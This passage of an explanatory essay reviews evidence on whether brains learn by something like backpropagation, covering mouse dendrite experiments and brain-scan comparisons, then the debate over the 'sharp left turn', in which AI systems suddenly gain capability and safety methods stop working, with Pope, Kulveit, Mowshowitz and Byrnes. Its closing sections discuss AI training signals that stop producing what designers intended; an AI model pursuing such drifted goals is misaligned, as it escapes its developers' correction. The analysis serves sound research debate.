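| Local rule, learning as the signal arrives | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 65.5 | 88.0 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 96.7 | 92.3 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 94.0 | 94.9 |

Paul Haider, one of the lead authors, told EBRAINS for *From brains to AI* that "we now beg to differ" with the view that brains can't do anything like backpropagation through time. The results support the idea that brains could do something like it, but they don't show that real neurons use the method. The group has only begun to look for signs of it in brain data.

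The tasks are also small. The MNIST-1D network had at most 42,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the purely spatial version of the theory got 38.0% of images wrong, compared with 39.4% for backpropagation on the same network. But that network is a 1990s design that does badly on these images however it is trained. Max and colleagues' tests were of similar size. These tasks are still harder than the handwritten digits that Lillicrap, Scellier and Bengio relied on in 2016. O'Reilly, who has good reason to seek an alternative to backpropagation, writes that nothing has displaced it in the most capable AI models.

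Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper with two others, spent years looking for a way that the brain could do backpropagation. His lecture slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain* start from networks whose layers first learn to reconstruct their own input, which he thought made backpropagation easy to implement. In 2023 he suggested that the brain may not use backpropagation at all, and that backpropagation may be the better algorithm. He reasoned that the language models of the time had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet stored far more facts than any one person knows.

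The comparison between language models and people leaves out how much data each learns from. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so what it knows depends on its data as well as its algorithm. A person has about 100 trillion synapses but lives for only two or three billion seconds, so learning a lot from each experience matters more than storing many facts in few connections. Backpropagation could be better at storing facts compactly but worse at learning from each experience.

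## Neuron-specific teaching signals in mice

To test whether a neuron receives its own error signal, researchers have to know what that signal should be, and they usually don't. Valerio Francioni, who worked on the problem at MIT, explained the difficulty to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences using the example of learning the piano. Recordings would show a player's brain activity changing with practice, but nobody could say which neurons should fire more to improve the playing.

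Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which neurons mattered. They used a brain-computer interface to move a picture according to the activity of a few neurons in a mouse's brain, and rewarded the mouse when the picture reached a target. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The following figures come from the preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

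### A task with a known right answer

The main experiment used six mice with their heads fixed under a microscope. Their neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. The researchers recorded pyramidal cells in a deep layer (layer 5) of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. On the first day they chose the eight or ten cells with the clearest signals and randomly split them into two equal groups, a helping group and a hindering group. The cells of the two groups were intermingled.

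The interface calculated

D = average activity of helping neurons − average activity of hindering neurons

and rotated a striped pattern from vertical (0°) towards horizontal (90°) as D rose. If the pattern reached 90° within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that a mouse's activity before training would have reached it in half of the trials.

With five neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a helping neuron raises D by 0.2, and one extra unit in a hindering neuron lowers it by 0.2. The correct instructions for the two groups therefore have the same size and opposite signs. Neurons were assigned to the groups at random, so a consistent difference between the groups should come from their roles in the task. A mouse can't succeed by becoming more alert, because raising every neuron's activity equally leaves D unchanged.

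The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They improved mostly by quieting the hindering neurons, while the helping neurons stayed about as active as before.

### Comparing a dendrite with its cell body

The researchers looked for the teaching signals in the apical dendrites, the branches at the far end of a pyramidal cell's long trunk. These branches mainly receive feedback from other brain areas, while the basal dendrites around the cell body mainly receive sensory input (reviewed in Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026, *Local processors*).

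A dendrite and its cell body usually light up together, so it is hard to tell much about the dendrite's own input from its brightness alone. Francioni and colleagues recorded each trunk about 15 times a second at two depths, near the cell body and just below the point where the trunk branches. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body. The residual is the actual dendritic signal minus the predicted one. For example, if the dendritic signal is usually 0.8 times the signal near the cell body, an event of size 10 near the cell body should come with one of size 8 in the dendrite. If the dendritic signal is 9, the residual is +1 and the event is amplified. If it is 7, the residual is −1 and the event is attenuated. Earlier work in brain slices had found relatively larger dendritic signals when current entered far out along the trunk,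 so the residual is a rough measure of how much input the dendrite itself received.

The residuals were partly predictable. In 82 of 466 cases, the activity of surrounding neurons over the previous two seconds carried significant information about whether an event would be amplified or attenuated. In those cases, a classifier was right 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. Six mice with at most ten controlling neurons each can't have had more than 60 in total, so the 466 cases must include the same neurons on different days. The statistical tests treat these as separate neurons, so the very small p-values in the preprint probably overstate the certainty.

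The residuals also contained information about the task. A classifier using the residuals of all the neurons recorded in a session could tell successful trials from failed ones with 57% accuracy from the two seconds before the outcome and 63% from the two seconds after it. With shuffled data, its accuracy was 49% and 52%.

### Opposite signs

When the error falls, both groups should respond in the same way if every dendrite receives the same error signal, and in opposite ways if each neuron's signal depends on its role. The researchers divided the task into two-second windows, sorted the windows by whether the pattern was turning towards the target or away from it, and averaged the residuals, measured in standard deviations.

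| | Helping neurons | Hindering neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The groups differ by about 0.15 standard deviations in each row, in opposite directions. The effect is so small that a single event would barely help in guessing which group a neuron belonged to. But the pattern appeared in all six mice, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if both directions were equally likely in each mouse.

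The pattern remained in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window. This matters because a helping neuron's firing itself makes the error fall, so the comparison might otherwise have reflected only how active the cells were. A result from the other neurons in view is harder to interpret. These neurons had no direct effect on the striped pattern, but those that tended to fire with the helping neurons had residuals like the helping neurons', and those that tended to fire with the hindering neurons had residuals like the hindering neurons'. They may have influenced the controlling neurons through their connections, in which case they deserved some of the credit. Or a dendrite may receive more input whenever the group of cells it belongs to is active, whether or not anything is being learned.

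In the table, the two groups of neurons differ in when their dendrites were amplified. If windows of rising and falling error are about equally common, the residuals average roughly −0.05 in both groups, so neither group received a steady push up or down. This doesn't quite match MIT's article, which describes some neurons as being told to increase their activity and others to decrease it. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might help control the pattern from moment to moment rather than serve as instructions for changing synapses.

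They also report that the signs of the signals predicted how activity changed over the two weeks. The hindering neurons, whose dendrites were attenuated while the error fell, became less active, and the helping neurons did not. This result compares two groups, and the main text doesn't report how well an individual neuron's signal predicted its later activity.

### Blocking the signals

To test whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers used a second set of mice, apparently four, judging by the number of sessions. They added a protein that responds to light to one type of inhibitory cell in the cortex's outermost layer, which suppresses the apical dendrites of the neurons below. With the light on throughout the task, the difference between helping and hindering neurons disappeared, and a classifier could no longer detect success or reward from the residuals.

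| | Trials succeeded, days 1–8 | Trials succeeded, days 9–14 | Rewards per minute, days 9–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | 63% | 80% | 3.8 |
| Light on | 51% | 56% | 1.9 |

The mice with the light on never did significantly better than chance. But the light also cut the rate of calcium events in the cell bodies nearly fivefold. The researchers reset the target to suit the lower activity, so the task was no harder at the start, but neurons that rarely fire may learn poorly for reasons unrelated to a missing teaching signal. Because the light was on from the first day to the last, the experiment also can't distinguish an effect on learning the task from an effect on performing it.

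Switching the light on only after the mice had learned would help show whether the dendritic signals teach the neurons or are part of performing the task. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, review a model in which a neuron depends less on its teaching input as it learns, so removing that input late should do little harm. They cite a result of this kind from the hippocampus, where inactivating one strong input pathway impaired mice's spatial learning but not their later recall. If trained mice failed as soon as the light came on, the dendritic signals would look more like part of performing the task.

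### Backpropagation or target learning

The experiment is good evidence that the cortex does not send the same signal to every dendrite. It shows two kinds of signal, one for each group, but this falls well short of showing a separate signal for each neuron. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory that accounts for neuron-specific error signals in dendrites. The theory predicts that inhibitory cells limit how many independent directions such feedback can take.

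It doesn't show that the signals are gradients either. The correct instruction was the same for every neuron in a group, so the task could test whether a signal had the right sign but not whether it had the right size for each neuron. The signals also followed the change in the error instead of the error itself. Suppose the pattern is at 30° and turning towards 90°, and later at 75° and turning away. D is too low in both cases, so under backpropagation the helping neurons would get a signal to increase their activity both times, and a stronger one the first time. In the mice, the helping neurons' dendrites were relatively amplified in the first case and attenuated in the second.

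Francioni and colleagues claimed evidence of a "backpropagation-like solution" in an earlier version of the abstract. In the 2025 version, they claim only a vectorised instructive signal, and they say in the discussion that the data could also fit a form of target learning, in which synapses change so that less feedback is needed next time to reach the desired activity. The dendrites seemed to carry both a target for their own cell body and information about the error.

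Opposite signs don't distinguish the two theories, because both predict them. Von Hünerbein and colleagues even show that Sacramento's dendritic model from the previous section, known as dendritic backpropagation, changes its weights in algebraically the same way as the dendritic target propagation model of *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*. In the circuit of Max and colleagues, learning resembles backpropagation when feedback affects the neurons weakly and becomes target-based when it affects them strongly.

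So a decisive test would measure how much feedback changes a neuron's own activity during learning. The residual can't measure this, because the researchers designed it to remove whatever the cell body's activity could explain.

Beumer (2025) tried a test of this kind in a master's thesis, *Credit Assignment in Cortex*, using recordings from the visual cortex of mice. After an animal has seen an image, its neurons sometimes repeat the activity pattern it caused. Beumer found that these repeats predicted how the response to the image would later change, and that their dynamics differed from those of the response itself. Backpropagation should leave activity nearly the same while the network learns, so Beumer concluded that the data fit target learning. This agrees with the result of de Haan and colleagues described in the previous section, but it isn't independent support, because Benjamin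 Grewe supervised the thesis and co-wrote de Haan's abstract. The thesis also builds on *Challenging Backpropagation*, an earlier preprint that compared the two theories in the same part of the brain. Beumer's argument also assumes that the cortex learns from feedback during the repeats.

O'Reilly's theory is also still open, because one cycle of prediction and outcome takes about 200 milliseconds, so a two-second window averages over about ten cycles.

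None of these studies tracks an error signal passing from one brain area to the next, as it would in backpropagation through many layers. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals they found come from, but suggest higher areas of cortex, chemicals such as dopamine, or nearby neurons. It is also unclear whether the same signals operate in ordinary learning, where no striped pattern continuously displays the error. *Credit Assignment During Learning*, a project at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, could fill one gap. It combines a brain-computer interface in mouse motor cortex with light stimulation of single neurons to track how their influence on other neurons changes.

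### Different rules within one neuron

Even a precise teaching signal to a neuron may not affect all its synapses in the same way. Backpropagation applies the same rule to all of a unit's incoming weights, but Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found two rules in single pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3. Synapses on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while those on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones were unaffected.

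A signal that makes the neuron fire more could therefore teach its basal synapses while the apical synapses kept changing in response to one another's activity. According to PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, the apical branches may be more electrically isolated from the rest of the cell, and their learning rule may serve to group related inputs.

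Layer 5 cells, the type in Francioni's experiment, may follow another learning rule. O'Reilly describes recent evidence that long-lasting voltage changes in their far dendrites can trigger rapid learning, with inhibitory feedback to prevent too much of it. He thinks this mechanism quickly adjusts the cortex's output to current needs, while slower error-driven learning builds the underlying representations. He notes that nobody has identified the signal that drives the fast mechanism. If Francioni's signals are part of it, they may reveal little about how the rest of the cortex learns.

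Dendrites can also learn before their cell body does. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Noguchi and colleagues recorded voltage in the hippocampus of mice exploring a virtual environment for water rewards. When the water moved to a new place, the dendrites near the cell body adjusted faster than those further out. When the whole environment changed, the far dendrites learned the new locations first and the cell body learned them later.

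Eilif Muller, a neuroscientist who was not involved in that experiment, takes it as evidence that learning in dendrites begins without supervision. In his team's unpublished simulations of rat cortex, to strengthen, synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with the neuron's firing, while distant synapses needed only enough neighbours active at the same time. Wright and colleagues saw something similar in living animals. This also suggests that some activity in distant dendrites reflects patterns in their input, without an error signal. But the neurons in this part of the hippocampus are densely interconnected, and the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau warned that what looks like a dendrite's own computation may come from the surrounding network.

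## Computed gradients compared with human brain recordings

Brain scanners record the whole human visual system at once, so they might show errors passing from one area to the next, though in far less detail than the microscope in the mouse experiment. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel and colleagues (May 2026) looked in scanner recordings for the order of events that backpropagation would produce. They found that the gradients of artificial vision models predict some human brain activity, but not in the order the researchers would expect of a brain that learns by backpropagation.

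### Predicting a brain response from a model

Researchers have compared vision models with brains for more than a decade by showing both the same pictures. For each picture, a model produces activations, the numbers its units pass forward from layer to layer. To predict the response at one place in the brain, the researchers fit a linear map, which multiplies each activation by an adjustable number and adds up the results. They fit the map on some pictures and test it on others.

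Activations in a network's early layers best predict responses in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Activations in later layers best predict responses in areas further along the visual pathway, some of which respond to whole objects. The brain responses that match later layers also tend to occur later in time.

Raugel and colleagues did the same with gradients. They ran each picture through a model, computed the loss, and ran the backward pass to get the gradients in every layer. They fitted maps from the activations and from the gradients to the brain recordings, then tested whether the gradients predicted anything in the recordings that the activations did not.

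Their main model was DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels. It trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are, so a picture is enough to compute a gradient. The researchers repeated the main comparison with eight vision models of varied design.

The comparison uses two kinds of brain recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which show where the brain is active but lag seconds behind the neurons. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* describes the fMRI dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000–10,000 photographs of scenes over 30–40 sessions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the brain's electric currents. It times activity to the millisecond but locates it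 much less precisely than fMRI. The MEG data come from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), for which four people looked at 22,448 pictures of objects.

### Three predictions

If the visual cortex ran a backward pass like a network's, with its areas as the layers, three things should follow:

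| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradients match brain activity later than activations do | Gradients did not peak later |
| Gradients of the last layers match first, and those of the early layers last | Gradients of all layers peaked at the same time |
| Gradients of later layers match areas further from V1, as activations do | The order was reversed |

For the third prediction, the researchers found the layer that best predicted each brain area and correlated its depth with the area's distance from V1. The correlation was 0.35 for activations and −0.27 for gradients, so areas far from V1 tended to match the gradients of early layers. Distance from V1 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the depth of the best layer for activations, and about 7% for gradients.

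The gradients still predicted brain activity that the activations could not, mainly in higher visual areas and at later times. This is consistent with the first row of the table, because gradients and activations share much of their information about a picture. Their overall predictions can therefore peak at the same time even if the activity that only the gradients predict comes late.

Raugel and colleagues also trained a DINOv3 model from scratch and repeated the comparison at several stages. The activations predicted the brain recordings better as training went on. The extra contribution of the gradients rose until about 10,000 training steps and then fell, in both the fMRI and the MEG data. The researchers suggest that a learning signal strengthens as the gradients begin to point towards useful changes, then fades as the outputs of the student and teacher networks converge.

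### A match without a learning signal

A gradient is a complicated function of the picture, and the brain also computes such functions, so the two could match and produce the extra predictions even if the brain were not learning anything.

The two-weight network shows how. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and a target of 2 for every input, a positive input x gives an activation of h = 2x. The gradient for w₁ is

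(x − 2) · 0.5 · x = 0.5x² − x

Suppose a brain area's response is x². No linear map from h alone can predict that response exactly, because h contains no squared term. But twice the gradient plus h equals x², so the activation and the gradient together predict it perfectly. Adding the gradient therefore improves the prediction even though the area receives no error and changes no synapses.

This could also account for part of the reversed order. The gradient for an early layer is computed backward through all the later layers, so it depends on the complex features they detect, which are also the features that higher visual areas respond to. It is less clear why the gradients of later layers would match areas near V1. One check would be to compute gradients from a loss with random targets. If these predicted the brain recordings equally well, the match would have little to do with learning.

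If the gradients match the brain only because both contain information about the picture, the match would not test the three predictions. The order of the gradients would not show how errors travel in the cortex, so the late, high-level match would not be evidence of learning, and the reversed order would not be evidence against backpropagation.

In a related criticism of the whole field, Bowers, Evans and colleagues (2022) argue that a network can predict brain responses to objects well while sharing little with biological vision. A linear map makes this easier because it can pick out whichever of the model's numbers happen to vary with the brain response and ignore the rest.

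The results of such comparisons can also depend on details of the analysis. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) reported that a single pass through the training data removed 90% of a backpropagation network's similarity to human V1, but only 25% of a predictive coding network's. An August correction withdrew the claim that local learning rules preserve more of this similarity, because the software had left one component of the predictive coding network in training mode during the tests. After the fix, 40 passes lowered the correlation with V1 by 0.040 under predictive coding and 0.031 under backpropagation. Leutenegger later added that, with other reasonable analysis choices, the trained backpropagation network matches V1 slightly better than an untrained one.

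Raugel's results are better supported, since they recurred across eight models, and a supplementary analysis combined three fMRI datasets with three from MEG or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A quirk of one model or dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But all the comparisons share a method, and repeating them wouldn't reveal a flaw in it.

### Which errors would the brain have?

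A gradient depends on the loss as well as the picture, so a different target changes it even if the activations stay the same. Raugel and colleagues had to use their models' losses, and nobody knows what loss the visual cortex lowers, if any. The gradient also depends on the current weights, so even a brain that used DINOv3's loss would make different errors from the model.

The people in the scanners also had little reason to change how they saw the pictures. In the fMRI experiment, they had to say whether they had seen each scene before, and in the MEG experiment, they pressed a button when an artificial image of an unrecognisable object appeared. Neither task taught them to see anything differently, and an adult who looks at a photograph of a dog may have almost no error to correct. The mice, by contrast, had to learn something new, and a moving pattern continuously showed them their error.

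If the brain constantly predicts its next input, as O'Reilly proposes, it would still make errors in these experiments. Many would concern the arrival of an unexpected picture, because unrelated pictures followed one another in random order. In the MEG experiment, each picture disappeared after half a second and the next appeared 0.8 to 1.2 seconds later, so any response after the first half-second could include a reaction to the picture's disappearance or an expectation of the next one. DINOv3's gradients come from single still images and reflect none of these effects. Raugel and colleagues suggest repeating the work with video models, including ones that learn by predicting the next frame.

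### What the instruments average together

*A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* estimates that a typical fMRI voxel, the smallest block of brain the scanner distinguishes, reflects the activity of 300,000–500,000 neurons in V1. MEG detects activity only when tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons are active together, according to *The brain timewise*, and currents that flow in opposite directions largely cancel.

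Such averaging could hide teaching signals like those in the mice, where the helping and hindering neurons lay side by side. When the error went from rising to falling, the dendritic signal increased by about 0.1 standard deviations in the helping neurons and decreased by about 0.19 in the hindering ones, but the average of the two groups changed by only about 0.04. In backpropagation too, neighbouring units in a layer often need corrections of opposite sign. Neurons in the human visual cortex could therefore receive individual teaching signals that barely show in a voxel.

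Most of the MEG signal comes from currents in the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells, where Francioni and colleagues found their teaching signals. But ordinary visual input also affects these currents. *Auditory cortex modelled as a dynamical network of oscillators* explains that excitatory input near the cell body drives current up the dendrite towards the surface of the cortex, while feedback to the dendrite's far end drives current down. The sensor records only the total, so a weaker upward current and a stronger downward one can produce the same reading.

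Coarse instruments explain a missing signal better than a reversed one. If averaging had only blurred a backward pass, we would expect a weak trend in the predicted direction. The reversed spatial order therefore needs another explanation, such as the information that early-layer gradients carry about complex features, or the possibility that the brain learns differently.

### How far the result counts against backpropagation

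Raugel and colleagues conclude in their abstract that brains and deep networks "likely rely on fundamentally different mechanisms" to learn similar representations. In their discussion, they are more cautious. They accept that gradient-based learning in the brain remains feasible in theory, and say only that it does not show the pattern in space and time that backpropagation predicts. The evidence supports this more cautious claim better. It is evidence against the idea that errors travel back through the brain from area to area as a separate, large-scale wave of activity, at least if those errors resemble the models' gradients.

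Several learning rules that synapses could carry out don't predict such a wave. In O'Reilly's theory, the error is a change over time in the activity of the same neurons that carry the visual signal. A map that predicts brain activity one moment at a time isn't designed to detect such a change. Connections in both directions also let the whole network settle together, so the errors of all areas could be present at once by the end of the outcome phase. That fits the finding that the gradients of all layers peaked together, but it doesn't explain the reversed spatial order.

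Errors might also travel only a short way. According to *Local learning is all you need* (2026), most researchers don't rule out gradient-like learning in the brain, but think it less likely the longer the chain of operations an error must cross. The paper describes a predictive coding network that usually confines each gradient to a single level of its hierarchy. If the visual cortex worked like this, each area could compute useful gradients for its own synapses without any error travelling from the highest areas back to V1. Raugel's test would then find no backward order. That result would correctly count against backpropagation through the whole visual system, but it wouldn't show whether individual areas use gradients.

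Finer scans could test some of these possibilities. In V1, connections from lower areas, higher areas and neighbouring neurons end at different depths. *Layer-Specific fMRI Reflects Different Neuronal Computations at Different Depths in Human V1* reports that high-field scanners can detect differences in neural processing between these depths. Researchers could therefore check whether gradients predict activity mainly at the depths where feedback arrives. Earlier studies of this kind acknowledged that differences between depths might reflect the density of blood vessels rather than neural activity.

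Raugel and colleagues recommend recordings from inside the brain, or animal experiments with controlled learning. A similar approach could work in people learning to tell unfamiliar shapes apart, with feedback after each answer. The experimenters would then know roughly how large the error was on each trial. A true teaching signal should be strong after mistakes and fade as the person improves.

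## What the brain evidence means for the comparison with evolution

Nobody yet knows how the brain determines which synapses to change. How much this matters for AI depends on which part of the comparison with evolution is being considered. Quintin Pope's argument for comparing AI training with a human lifetime, rather than with evolution, depends partly on how often brains learn and partly on how they learn.

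### Pope's argument

Pope was responding to a forecast known as the sharp left turn, in which AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept them safe stop working. Nate Soares and others who take this forecast seriously point to human evolution. Selection slowly built brains, and brains then built civilisation in a tiny fraction of the time. Pope replies with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

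1. Selection changes genes. Genes set up a brain's learning rules and reward circuits, but they don't contain what the brain goes on to learn.
2. Brains learn in far more steps than selection takes. At two updates a second, a person makes about 1.2 billion by the age of 20, while selection takes one step.
3. In most species, almost all of this learning disappears when the animal dies.
4. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, which store what the network has learned, and developers keep those weights.
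5. Gradient descent therefore corresponds to learning within a life. Selection corresponds to whatever sets up the learning.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also from 2023, Pope sets out the correspondence in three levels:

| | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
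| Applies it to the current situation | Neural activity | Activations |

Pope argues that once people could pass on knowledge through culture, they could build on learning that had previously been lost. He estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as selection. AI developers have no comparable store of unused learning, because they already use most of their computation to train weights. One method that puts a learner inside another learner used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner learner as in the outer one, far less than a billion times as much. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

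Pope's other conclusion, about goals, is that the difference between ancient and modern human behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI system will behave after training. Someone raised on the savannah 100,000 years ago and someone raised in a modern city are two learners trained on different data, whereas an AI system that meets new situations after training is a single learner.

The figure of 100,000 counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. That equivalence is a guess, because selection may pass on anything from a small fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits per generation, and nobody has measured the information in a brain update. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times as fast as selection.

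### Why genes can't specify what a brain will learn

The genome is much too small to list a brain's connections. It can store about six billion bits, and a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which leaves one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Genes might still specify a few important connections, such as one from the idea of death to fear.

Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes probably can't connect a learned concept to a fear circuit, because the concept forms through experience, in neurons that nobody can identify beforehand. Similarly, AI developers can't write a program before training a network that will read its internal state and report the network's estimate of how many trees are nearby. But sensory nerve cells are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude face detector to cells in the retina and have it trigger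 a reward.

People blind from birth use areas of the brain very differently from sighted people, which Turner cites as evidence against the idea that important concepts develop in roughly the same place in everyone. A genetic circuit that checked for the concept of a person where sighted people have it would miss it in blind people, who still care about others. This doesn't rule out more sophisticated circuits, but Turner put the chance that genes can detect several interesting mental events of this kind at 3%.

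Pope concludes that selection could not have made people want descendants as such, especially since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you control only the shape of its fuselage at take-off.

Genes have ways around the problem. In a comment on Turner's essay, one reader gives the example of imprinting, in which a chick learns to follow its parent. An innate circuit only has to detect something large that moves nearby. This is usually a parent, and the rest of the brain then learns a more detailed concept of it. Because the circuit detects only size and movement, chicks also imprint on people. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, adds that animals had bodily systems for regulating hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from those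 systems, so new concepts become linked to the systems as they form.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the most detailed account of such links. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he describes a person's learned understanding of the world as "a large unlabeled data structure" that innate circuits must somehow connect to. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his proposed solution. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict innate reactions, such as flinching or crying, from whatever is active in the learned part of the brain. A simple rule for one of them would be

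Δwᵢ = η · (s − a) · cᵢ

where cᵢ is the activity of neuron i, s is the innate reaction, a = Σ wᵢcᵢ is the predicted reaction, and η is the step size.

Suppose a wasp stings a child twice. Each sting gives s = 1, the neuron for "wasp" has an activity of 1, its weight starts at zero, and η is 0.5. The weight rises to 0.5 after the first sting and 0.75 after the second. The next time the child thinks of a wasp, the assessor predicts a reaction of 0.75, and the fear circuits can respond without a sting. No gene had to specify the wasp neuron, because the rule strengthened its weight when its activity coincided with pain. If both stings happened at a picnic, the neurons for "wasp" and "picnic" would each end up with a weight of 0.5, and the child would fear picnics as well as wasps.

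The theory is still speculative, and the *Asterisk* article calls it far from validated in its details. But it shows how genes could shape what people care about by supplying a training signal, without containing the concepts themselves. This is enough to support Pope's comparison between the genome and training code. Turner accepts that genes can supply such a signal through the senses.

Unlike genes, backpropagation can reach every weight. But nobody has labelled the weights, so developers can't make it attach a reward to one concept and not to another that was always present at the same time. In the wasp example, it would have divided the credit between wasps and picnics in the same way. This limits what follows for AI from Pope's argument that gradient descent acts directly on an AI system's values and thinking, while selection can act only on the learning process.

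### Kulveit on culture

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Kulveit disputes the premise that animals lose almost all of their learning at death. Animals influence the next generation through teaching, imitation, hormones, chemical changes to DNA, inherited microbes and structures such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of a monkey's cortex are mirror neurons, which respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit asks why animals didn't pass on more of their learning if doing so was so valuable and they already had the means.

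Kulveit suggests that they passed on as much as was worthwhile, until something else made further learning more valuable. That something could have been culture itself, which he describes as a second evolutionary search that runs across many brains and outlives each of them. In a thought experiment, an ancestor who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a 50% advantage in fitness. Animals that could easily copy 128 bits might go a very long time before one of them found the string, and then change abruptly. Kulveit says that because nobody knows whether human history was like this, nobody can rule out a similar jump in AI.

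The mirror neurons are weak evidence, because monkeys have them but learn far less from one another than people do. One commenter objected that none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge without language. Kulveit replied that language is exactly the kind of invention that could cause a sudden change. Pope accepts that other conditions were probably necessary too, such as paying attention to others of their species. But he argues that any explanation has the same implications for AI if it also says that people began to use a large amount of learning that had been going to waste. This doesn't fully answer Kulveit, who doubts that so much learning was being wasted.

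The dispute matters more for the speed of progress than for credit assignment. Culture reaches a child as words, examples and corrections, and the child's synapses still have to change in response. Pope compares this process to training a model on data from a better model. So even if animals pass on much more than he assumed, gradient descent still corresponds to what happens in the child's brain.

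Kulveit also thinks evolution producing brains is a reasonably good parallel for training producing a system that pursues its own aims. Here gradient descent takes the place of evolution. The comparison has some basis, because a language model can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. But gradient descent stores facts and skills in the same weights that let the model learn from a prompt, while selection can't store a lifetime's knowledge in genes. The parallel is therefore incomplete even for systems that learn a great deal after training.

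### What evidence an analogy can still provide

Pope's strongest claim is that if we understand why human progress accelerated, and the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that we would surely have different expectations of AI if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, so what we actually observe must also be some evidence about AI.

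Pope answered in a comment under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Soares thinks general features of learning systems cause sharp left turns, and that humans would have been very unlikely to have one if this were not so. Pope thinks humans would almost certainly have had one whether or not Soares is right, because of the wasted learning.

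Suppose you give the general theory a 20% chance before considering human history, and the theory makes a human left turn certain. If the left turn was also certain without the theory, your estimate stays at 20%. If it had a 90% chance without the theory, your estimate rises to 22%, and if it had a 50% chance, to 33%. So Mowshowitz is right that history provides some evidence unless Pope is completely sure of his explanation, and Pope is right that it may not provide much. Kulveit's doubts about what caused the acceleration are a reason to put the chance of a left turn without the theory below 90%.

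Mowshowitz was also not much reassured by the idea that each generation of people learns afresh, because the result would then depend heavily on data and training conditions, and developers will keep changing both as they build more capable systems. Pope replied that an AI system's character could hardly come from anything else, since whatever programmers do affects it through training. This reply defends his comparison, but it doesn't show that programmers know which conditions to choose.

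### Byrnes replaces evolution with a designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training. In *Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, he too compares the genome to a program's code and learning within a lifetime to training. But he thinks Pope's account of human progress covers how people produce and pass on ideas while leaving out how they select the better ones and build on them indefinitely. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without software to check their proofs because they had learned to recognise when an idea made sense, a judgement that improves with practice.

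A person's learning therefore depends partly on a signal that earlier learning produced. Pope describes a similar process for AI, in which a model generates many outputs, is trained on those that a classifier scores highly, and then repeats the cycle. He acknowledges that in most fields the scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Chess is an exception because its rules always determine who won.

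Byrnes then imagines a designer called Ev in evolution's place. Ev wants humans to be genetically fit, so she gives them a learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, including a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, then leaves for 100,000 years. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. The drives still work, but people have used new technology to satisfy them in ways she never imagined.

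This version avoids Pope's main objection because Ev, like a programmer, chooses the learning algorithm and the reward. But she never corrects anyone during those 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a system and keep training it, which Byrnes calls an important difference. The story also spans many generations of people, each starting afresh, so it doesn't show how a single learner changes. It does show that a training signal can stop producing what its designer wanted even if it still measures what the designer chose.

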